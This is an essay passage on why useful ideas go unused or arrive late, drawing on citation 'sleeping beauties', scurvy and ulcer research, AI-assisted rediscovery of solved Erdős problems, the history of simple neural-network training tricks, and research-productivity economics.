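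### Sleeping beauties

An idea can also go unused because hardly anyone reads the paper that contains it. In 2004, Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that attract a lot of attention after a long period with almost none. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for them among 22 million papers published over more than a century.

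They gave each paper a score, B. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they took the amount by which actual citations fell short of the line and divided it by the actual number, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results. If nobody cites a paper for 50 years and then 100 papers cite it in a single year, the line rises by two citations a year and B is 2,450, which would put the paper 14th on the list. If five papers had cited it in each of the earlier years, B would be only about 470.

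Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so the number of sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff score one chooses. One per cent of the papers scored above 33, which is roughly the score of a paper that nobody cites for a dozen years and that then gets six citations in one year. The thousand highest-scoring papers, about one in 22,000, scored at least 318. For about 80% of these, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, even though people in that discipline had often had decades to notice the paper.

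However, a late rise in citations doesn't always mean that people overlooked the idea. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide came second on the list, but few people needed it until physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Its citations rose sharply in 2007. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis was overlooked for 101 years by this measure, but Harold Hotelling worked out the method again in 1933, and statisticians used it for decades without citing Pearson.

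The study also misses papers that are still asleep. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) reports that a paper's chance of ever waking falls steeply the longer it goes almost uncited. The database that Ke and colleagues used contained another 12.8 million papers with no citations at all. Most are probably of little use, but nobody has checked. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were about practical applications, so some of the papers still asleep might describe useful inventions.

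### Scurvy and stomach ulcers

In 1747 the British naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The test took a week. The pair who ate oranges and lemons did by far the best, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. James Lancaster had already given his crew lemon juice on a voyage to the East Indies in 1601, but the Royal Navy didn't issue it to the whole fleet until 1795.

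Two patients were not much evidence, and Lind thought damp air and poor digestion helped cause scurvy. Fresh fruit was expensive and didn't keep, so he recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup. Heating destroys most of the vitamin C, so a surgeon who tried the syrup could reasonably have decided that lemons didn't work.

The navy later lost the cure. In the 1860s it replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, whose juice was only about a quarter as effective. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so for years nobody noticed. Then in 1876 scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition whose crews had drunk lime juice all winter. Many doctors began to blame tainted tinned meat instead. Explorers who lived on fresh meat stayed well, which supported this theory. Fresh meat contains a little vitamin C, but nobody knew about vitamins yet. In 1907 Axel Holst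 and Theodor Frølich discovered in Norway that guinea pigs get scurvy too, which was lucky, because most animals make their own vitamin C. Researchers could then test any food on guinea pigs in a few weeks.

Stomach ulcers have a similar history. Several doctors had seen bacteria in the stomach by 1954, when the American physician Eddy Palmer examined tissue from 1,180 patients and found none. He concluded that the earlier samples had been contaminated, but he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics. A medical journal rejected his paper, and the authorities fined him. He had not run a controlled trial and couldn't say which bacterium the antibiotics were killing.

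Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, grew the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982 and found it in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers. Other doctors had good reasons to hesitate to blame it for ulcers. About half the people in the world carried it, most of them never had an ulcer, and it might have moved into tissue that was already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, which inflamed his stomach but did not give him an ulcer.

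The convincing test, which took a year, was to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. Marshall published a trial of 100 patients in 1988. Ulcers returned in 21% of patients cleared of the bacteria and 84% of those who were not. An American expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, twelve years after Warren and Marshall grew the bacterium. That is fairly quick for a change in medical practice, but Palmer's negative result had already stood for decades.

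In both histories, an easy test gave the wrong result because of a detail nobody knew was important, such as how to preserve the juice or which stain to use. So an idea can be easy to confirm for someone who gets every detail right and still fail its first tests.

### Solved problems on a list of open ones

Mathematicians can lose a correct proof, even though it doesn't fail in this way. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed problems in hundreds of papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them, and he put the list on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that an "open" label there meant, in practice, that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

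Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts how, in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. The problem came from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, too many to go through by hand. Sawhney gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first try. He and Mark Sellke then ran the same search on every open problem on the site, finding complete solutions to ten and important partial results on ten more.

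Google DeepMind ran a larger project on 700 open problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and that their system seems to have solved another five for the first time. They think the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The answers had gone unnoticed for various reasons:

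| Problem | Where the answer was | Why people missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős himself and Donald Newman | Erdős asked the question afterwards, apparently without seeing that his own theorem answered it |
| 397 | A selection test for China's mathematical Olympiad team | It was a contest question, which one person online had called too easy |
| 515 | A 1984 paper on a more general question | It used different terms and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem |
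| 1043 | A remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper | Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked |

An ordinary search engine works only with the right words, and in most of these cases a searcher could not have guessed them. A language model can start from the statement of the problem and look for papers that imply the answer, though it sometimes has to supply a missing step. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about splitting part of a network into two halves, and supplied the step of taking the larger half, which gave the partial result needed.

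Each of these two searches found published solutions to only about 1% of the problems it covered. Others were searching too, and by early 2026 AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through literature search, according to Scientific American. Other lists of open problems have also included solved ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to drop an algebra question because the answer had already been published.

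### Old results announced as new

Some people mistook the old solutions for new ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that the model had found papers he hadn't known about. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post soon came down.

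On Christmas morning that year, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 and presented it as the first by an AI working alone. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and said he had made this mistake twice, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

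AI models can also cause this mistake. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it proved half of the answer, and they worked out the other half. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that his proof of the first half was exactly the same as GPT-5's. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro the same question, it named Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism", and they could not rule it out for their own results even after reading the system's logs.

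It is harder to show that a proof is new than that it is correct, because a computer can check every step but no search can establish that nobody published it before. After an AI system solved problem 728 in January 2026, a forum user known for finding old solutions looked for one and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) allows that one may exist. Tao noted at the time that in most earlier cases somebody had later found a solution in the literature. The balance had changed by the end of June 2026, when *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted 57 problems on which AI had produced results largely by itself with no comparable earlier work known, and 24 for which people found such work afterwards.

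### What better search can recover

Better search can produce useful results without new ideas. It works best when somebody has already written down the question, as Erdős did, and when a reader can confirm the answer. Bloom's list mattered as much as the AI models, because people could use it to see what to look for. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a paper Bloom co-wrote, reports that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular.

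Searching the literature would have helped less with scurvy. A doctor in 1880 with a perfect index of medical writing would have found Lind's trial, but also other supposed cures and recent reports that lime juice had failed in the Arctic, and he would still have had to decide which to believe.

The value of a search therefore depends on how hard it is to check what it finds. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 old papers that might solve open problems in mathematics. If each takes an hour to check, one mathematician can check them all in about six months. If the system instead suggests 1,000 treatments of the kind Swanson proposed, testing each in a trial as small as the fish oil trial would take 32,000 patients, and many of the results would still be uncertain.

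## The simple neural-network tricks said to have taken decades

Yudkowsky and Soares use neural networks as evidence that simple solutions can take decades to find. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes three tricks. The first is to scale down the random numbers a network starts with, so that later numbers don't become huge. The second is to replace the sigmoid, a more complicated curve, with the function max(x, 0), known as the rectifier or ReLU. The third is to take larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first trick arrived six decades after the first neural networks of 1943, and that the third, as far as they know, first appeared in 2012.

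Each trick takes a line or two of code, and anyone with a working network can try it. The relevant papers survive, so the tricks' dates are easier to check than those of the stethoscope or the safety pin.

### How a layered network learns

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple activation function, such as the sigmoid or the rectifier. Without activation functions, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

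Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The computer calculates how quickly the network's error would change as each weight increases. This rate of change is the gradient. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. The size of each step is the gradient multiplied by a number called the learning rate.

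Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradients, starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time. The gradient for an early weight is a product that includes the slope of the activation function in every later layer. When many of these slopes are small, the gradient becomes tiny. In 1991 the German student Sepp Hochreiter described this vanishing gradient problem in his thesis.

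Yudkowsky and Soares date the first use of gradients to train several layers to 1967. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularized backpropagation with a 1986 paper, though they didn't discover it. Nobody needed these tricks until people were training layered networks with gradients, so the wait for them began in 1967 at the earliest. 1986 is a more reasonable start, because few people were trying to train networks this way before then. Counting from 1943 adds at least 24 years when the tricks had no use.

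### The rectifier

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is s(1 − s), where s is the output, so the slope is never more than 1/4. Leaving aside the weights, ten layers of sigmoids therefore multiply a gradient by at most (1/4)^10, or about one millionth. Large weights could make up for this, but they also push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is even smaller (about 1/150 at x = 5).

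A rectifier has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. A gradient therefore passes through active units unchanged, however many layers there are, and stops at inactive ones. In a newly initialised network, about half the units are inactive for any given input, but the gradient can still travel through the others.

Researchers already had a partial solution. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a stretched sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, and its slope reaches 1. Course notes at Willamette University recommend it for this reason and add that many people use the sigmoid only "for historic reasons". Computer scientist Yann LeCun used tanh in his 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The rectifier should therefore be compared with tanh, a much stronger alternative than the sigmoid.

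Alston Householder used the rectifier function in 1941 in a mathematical model of nerve cells, and Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969 in a layered network that picked out features of images. Fukushima designed the connections instead of training them by gradient descent. Neuroscientists kept using rectifiers because they resemble real neurons, which rarely fire at their maximum rate. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that most earlier studies of rectifiers concerned recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into them. As with the maser, the specialists who had the component were a different group from those who had the problem it would solve.

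Three groups then took up the rectifier within three years. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues found that some form of rectification was very important for recognising objects, because without it positive and negative signals cancelled out when the network averaged them. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton arrived at the rectifier as an approximation to many copies of a simple on-off unit. Glorot and colleagues tested it in ordinary deep networks in 2011. The groups knew of each other's work, so this wasn't a true multiple discovery. But this burst of activity after forty years suggests that something had changed, and the most likely change is that many more people had been trying to train deep networks since 2006.

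Glorot and colleagues tested a sensible objection to the rectifier, that units stuck at zero would block the gradient. They tried a smooth version that never quite reaches zero. On photographs of toys, the smooth version had an error rate of 17.68%. As they made its bend sharper, the error fell steadily, reaching 16.40% with the rectifier itself. The following table compares the rectifier with tanh on four sets of images.

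| Images | Number used for training | Error with tanh | Error with rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.43% |
| Small colour photographs | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.86% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 233,172 | 19.29% | 16.40% |
| Distorted handwritten characters | about 82 million | 36.46% | 32.64% |

On the digits, the difference is 14 mistakes in 10,000. It may not be due to the rectifiers alone, because Glorot and colleagues also reversed the sign of half the rectifiers' outputs and added a penalty to keep more units at zero.

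The bigger benefit of rectifiers was that they made pre-training unnecessary. Since 2006, researchers had got deep networks to work by first training each layer on unlabelled data. On the images of toys, a tanh network needed this pre-training to get its error down to 17.66%, and the rectifier network did better without it.

### Scaled starting weights

Starting weights need scaling because a unit's sum tends to grow with its number of inputs. If the weights are random, independent and zero on average, the variance of the sum is the number of inputs times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. With 1,000 inputs and weights of variance 1, each layer multiplies the variance by 1,000 and the typical size of the numbers by about 32. Without activation functions, five layers would make the numbers about 30 million times larger. Sigmoid and tanh units have bounded outputs,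 so large sums push them to the flat ends of their curves, where the gradient vanishes.

The numbers passed forward through a network keep the same typical size from layer to layer if the weights have variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Dividing weights of variance 1 by √n gives them this variance. Gradients travel backward, so they keep the same size if the variance is 1/m, where m is the number of units in the next layer. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) proposed 2/(n + m) as a compromise.

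People often cite this paper for the trick, but it describes dividing by √n as a "commonly used heuristic". The usual practice was to draw weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. Numbers drawn evenly between −a and a have variance a²/3, so these weights had variance 1/(3n), a third of what the calculation requires. When layers are equal in size, the new rule makes the weights √3, or about 1.7, times larger. The advance in 2010 was to notice that the usual weights were slightly too small.

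A factor of 1.7 hardly matters in one layer, but it compounds across layers. The table shows how much of a gradient remains after it passes back through several layers, for each cause of shrinking separately.

| Layers | Sigmoid slopes, at best | Older rule for starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/1.7 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/243 |

The older rule goes back at least to 1988, when Léon Bottou used it in a network for recognising speech. A 1994 survey by Thimm and Fiesler, in *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, lists several researchers who divided by √n, mostly with little theory or testing to support it. Thimm and Fiesler then compared the rules on eight real data sets, using networks with only one hidden layer between the input and the output. The results could neither confirm nor reject the idea that weights should shrink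 as n grows, and a small fixed variance worked nearly as well. The experiments took several months of computing time, even with crude stopping rules chosen to shorten them.

*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), based on a 1996 talk, recommended initial weights with variance 1/n. This matches the calculation above exactly and was published twelve years before Glorot and Bengio's paper.

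Starting weights could matter a great deal in networks with five hidden layers. When Glorot and Bengio trained tanh networks of this depth to recognise pairs of geometric shapes, their new rule for choosing starting weights reduced the error from 27.15% to 15.60%. On handwritten digits, the error fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%.

Even then, not everyone used the rule. AlexNet, whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest convinced many people that deep learning worked, used the same variance for the starting weights in every layer. Chintala (2014) reported that networks of this size needed far fewer passes through the data with better starting weights and told readers to go back to the 1998 paper.

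### Larger steps for small gradients

If the gradients in the first layer are a thousand times smaller than those in the last, no single learning rate suits both. A rate that is safe for the last layer will hardly move the weights in the first. Jacobs (1987), in *Increased Rates of Convergence Through Learning Rate Adaptation*, suggested giving every weight its own rate and letting it change during training. The work appeared in a journal in 1988. Under the rule, as described in Willamette University's *Delta-Bar-Delta (Jacobs)*, the computer compares each weight's current gradient with an average of earlier ones, then raises that weight's learning rate if they point the same way and lowers it if they don't.

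Jacobs also counted momentum as a version of this idea. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. If the fraction is 0.9 and the gradient stays the same, the steps grow towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times their original size. Momentum was already part of the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, so a simple form of the third trick arrived along with the method it improves. But momentum scales the steps from large and small gradients by the same factor, so very small gradients still produce very small steps.

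In 1993 Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published a more drastic rule called Rprop, which uses the sign of the gradient but not its size. Each weight has its own step size, which grows by a fifth if the gradient's sign is the same as last time and halves if the sign changes. A weight whose gradient is one millionth can then move as far as one whose gradient is 1, so in principle Rprop deals directly with vanishing gradients.

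Both rules had the serious limitation of needing the gradient over the whole training set before each step. For large data sets, it is much faster to estimate the gradient from a few examples and take a step immediately, but the estimates are noisy. In a 2012 lecture, Hinton gave the example of a weight whose gradient is 0.1 on nine small batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The average is zero, so the weight should stay about where it is, but Rprop would move it nine times in one direction and once in the other.

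Hinton presented his solution, RMSProp, as a version of Rprop for small batches. It divides each gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example, all ten batches use nearly the same divisor, so the steps roughly cancel. RMSProp enlarges the steps for any weight with small gradients, whether or not those gradients agree in direction. The trick Yudkowsky and Soares describe is therefore closer to the rule Jacobs published 24 years before RMSProp.

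### Which dates were late

To make these histories easier to compare, the table separates the same four kinds of date used earlier for the stethoscope and the mouse. It uses 1986 as the date when all three tricks became possible.

| Trick | First idea | Good evidence that it worked | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 1941 for the function, about 2009 for training deep networks | 2009 to 2011 | After 2012 |
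| Scaled starting weights | 1988 or earlier | 2010 for deep networks | Early to mid-2010s |
| Larger steps for small gradients | 1986 to 1988 | 1988 for whole training sets, 2012 for small batches | Mid-2010s |

Only the rectifier took decades to discover, about 23 years from 1986. Researchers had the idea of scaling starting weights within about two years, but good evidence that the exact scale mattered came late and was hard to get from shallow networks. Adaptive step sizes also appeared within about two years, but a version that worked with small batches took another 24 years.

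Yudkowsky and Soares are still partly right about the last two. A researcher in 2000 who wanted to train a ten-layer network would have found no textbook that combined all three tricks and showed that they worked. It would have helped little that someone had already published each part. But when people know an idea and don't use it, the remedy is different from when nobody has had the idea.

### Taking modern tricks back to 1989

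In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy directly tested what a better-informed researcher could have done in 1989. He rebuilt LeCun's digit-recognition network from that year, which had 9,760 adjustable numbers and had learned from 7,291 small images. The original data were lost, so he made a similar set from a later collection. He then added modern methods one at a time, without making the network bigger or slower to use.

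| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 1989 result | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.1% |
| Modern measure of error during training | 87 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive steps (AdamW) | 72 | 3.6% |
| Copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and rectifiers | 32 | 1.6% |
| All of these and 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.3% |

The three famous tricks made little difference here. The 1989 network already scaled its starting weights by the number of inputs, although the exact formula is unclear in the scan of the paper. Replacing tanh with rectifiers in the original network gave no substantial improvement. Switching to AdamW, which adapts its step sizes, removed 15 mistakes, but AdamW also added weight decay, a small pull on the weights towards zero, which may account for some of the improvement. LeCun's team had also used a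 separate step size for each weight, but didn't believe it sped up learning very much.

Most of the improvement came from two other simple ideas. Training on shifted copies of the images removed 29 mistakes. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them, accounts for most of the 11 that disappeared in the next step. The hardware of 1989 could have handled both. Training on shifted images would have taken about eight days instead of three, and training the final version almost twelve. This is better evidence of neglect than anything in the history of the rectifier, though it assumes a researcher who already knew what to try.

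Someone who didn't know which ideas would work would have spent twelve days on each bad guess, and one computer could test about thirty ideas a year. Dropout became easy to check partly because computers improved. Karpathy's laptop ran the original training in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the 1989 workstation, so a twelve-day test now takes about six minutes.

Increasing the training data to 50,000 images reduced the original network's mistakes from 82 to 54 without any new ideas, though in 1989 someone would have had to pay to have the extra images labelled. After the changes in the table, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further progress in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer. Several important later inventions, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, matter only in much larger networks.

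### Improvements that grow with scale

Karpathy's network was tiny, so its results give little evidence about which ideas help large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much new ideas help language models at different scales. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation these models needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

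Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain with small models. They changed one component at a time, including the activation function, the schedule for changing the learning rate during training, and the rule for choosing steps. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the benefits of the changes partly overlapped.

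The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grew with the amount of computation. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives an advantage of about 350 times for the switch to an early Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to two changes whose gains depend on scale: this switch and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

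A researcher with a small computer could therefore test a very good idea correctly and find it unimpressive. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, so even careful tests would not reveal their value without more computing power.

However, the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million adjustable numbers, and nobody has put as much work into tuning large LSTMs as large Transformers. The study also begins in 2012, when the three tricks already existed, so it is only indirect evidence about them. Its most relevant finding is that adaptive steps improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every size tested. This suggests that people didn't have to wait for large models to see the value of adaptive steps.

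*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what extreme dependence on scale would look like. If A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the amount of training computation, a model's capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. When A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and better algorithms would not increase it. If T rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000.

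The same work gives another possible reason for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have developed ideas that work best at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If so, there might have been many ideas that help small models and few people looking for them. Recent speed records for training small language models make this plausible.

### Neglect, or a wait for better computers

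The best evidence that computers and data mattered more than the tricks is a digit-reading network from 2010 by Dan Cireşan and colleagues. According to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, it had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, and it made only 35 mistakes on 10,000 digits. It had no pre-training or special structure, and it used a form of tanh rather than rectifiers. It relied instead on a graphics processor and about 800 passes through the training images, with new distortions of every image each time.

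Some researchers who lived through the period remember it the same way. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu quotes one who had heard Hinton speak at Berkeley around 1981. This researcher thought computing power made the biggest difference, and didn't know how much the "slightly different squashing function" mattered.

A rough calculation suggests when people could have noticed the rectifier's advantage. LeCun's 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image. The three-layer networks that Glorot and colleagues used on digits needed about 2.8 million and had seven times as many training images, so one pass through the data took about 300 times as much computation. The 1989 workstation would have needed about two and a half years for the same number of passes. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the run would have taken about a month in 1999, and would have shown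 that the rectifier got 14 more digits right out of 10,000. The toy images, where the rectifier had a clearer advantage, took about 27 times as much computation as the digits, so that run would have taken a month in around 2009.

These dates are crude, because a good laboratory had faster machines than an ordinary workstation, and a researcher could have chosen a smaller problem that shows the difference clearly. In 1991, a network with ten layers of ten units would have been enough to show that gradients vanish and that rectifiers let them through. But it wouldn't have shown that a deep network was worth training. Most people had little reason to want ten layers until they had enough data and computing power to benefit from them.

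On this evidence, perhaps ten years of the rectifier's 23-year delay were avoidable. Researchers knew about vanishing gradients from the early 1990s, the function was in the neuroscience literature, and the first useful experiments became practical around the end of the decade. Researchers instead worked on other solutions, such as pre-training and the LSTM, which gives gradients a path with a slope of 1 through a recurrent network.

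Researchers may also have been able to keep the sigmoid. Yilmaz and Poli, in *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*, found that deep sigmoid networks train well if their starting weights have a suitable negative average. That change is as simple as the rectifier, and anyone who could train a deep network could have tried it. By the time Yilmaz and Poli reported it, most people had stopped using sigmoids in their hidden layers.

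## The rising cost of new ideas

The rectifier had to wait for faster computers, and making computers faster has taken more and more research. Since the early 1970s chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. Economists have found similar increases in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. The data were not designed to show whether ideas that need little research have run out.

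### Growth divided by researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Moore's law amounts to continuous growth of about 35% a year. If 100 researchers achieve that, each accounts for 0.35 percentage points. If the same growth later takes 1,800 researchers, each accounts for about 0.02 points, and research productivity has fallen 18-fold.

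"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. For chips, it adds up the spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. Other reasonable choices of which spending to include give a fall in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Using Intel's spending alone would give a fall of about 350-fold, because in 1971 Intel was a young company that did 0.4% of the industry's research.

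| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
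| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Some of these figures depend heavily on what counts as research. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn and rose by about two thirds for cotton. The disease figures measure research effort by the number of published clinical trials. If all publications are counted, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2.

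Across the whole economy, new technologies have not fully made up for diminishing returns in older ones. If they had, 23 times as much research should have produced much faster growth, but growth slowed a little. On this measure, research productivity halves about every 13 years.

The cost of chip research rose quickly mainly because chips improved so quickly. Bloom and colleagues use a formula in which research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level a technology has reached and β measures how fast returns diminish. They estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy as a whole. Each doubling of chip density therefore made research about 13% less productive, while a doubling of the economy's overall productivity would make it about 90% less productive. Of all the cases for which they could estimate β, research productivity fell least per unit of progress for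 chips.

### Percentages or amounts

These results depend on counting a given percentage improvement as the same amount of new ideas, however advanced the technology already is. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as the original, and the next doubling adds another 33 million times the original density. If we count transistors added per researcher instead of percentages, research productivity in chips rose more than 150,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

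Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Alston and Pardey (2022) write in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* that they would have objected much less to a paper with that title and no broader claim.

The objection is strong for chips, but the choice of measure makes much less difference outside computing. Corn yields roughly doubled over the period, so a 1% gain at the end was worth about twice as many bushels as at the start. Counting bushels instead of percentages would reduce the 52-fold fall to about 26-fold. The figures for drugs and years of life saved already measure amounts, and they fell too.

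### A higher record to beat

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum set out to explain why research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw production techniques at random from a fixed pool. A technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for making the same product.

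Patents then become rarer for the same reason that sporting records do. After n draws, the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1/(n + 1), whatever the pool contains. The chance is about 1% after 100 draws and 0.01% after 10,000. Doubling the number of draws produces about 0.69 new records on average, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns has the same shape, although he derived it from ignorance about how hard problems are. For steady patenting to produce steady growth, each record must also beat the last by the same percentage on average. An earlier version of the paper, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows that this happens only if the quality of techniques follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest.

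In the model, every draw takes the same effort, and the breakthrough on the ten-thousandth draw can be as simple as the one on the tenth. The later breakthrough takes more total effort only because more failures come before it. People often describe this as running out of low-hanging fruit, but nobody in the model uses up the easy ideas. A field could therefore require the rising research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured and still keep finding ideas that look obvious afterwards.

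In this deliberately simple model, the pool never changes, so one discovery can't make another easier. Researchers also can't aim at neglected products, although Kortum recognises that they may want to.

### More to learn first

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) gives a different reason why new ideas take more and more effort in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. People are born knowing nothing, so as knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject and working in teams.

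Jones found signs of both in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 categories of technology. People who invented alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which suggests that they were more specialised. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To find their ages, Jones looked up names and postcodes on a website of public birth records, which gave a unique match for about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors. He warns that the matched inventors were not a random sample.

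He then compared fields, measuring the knowledge behind a patent by the number of earlier patents in its citation tree. Inventors in deeper fields were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they got their first patent at about the same age as inventors elsewhere. Jones attributes this to career choice. If one field required ten more years of study for the same income, few people would enter it, so people in deep fields learn a smaller part of the subject instead. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

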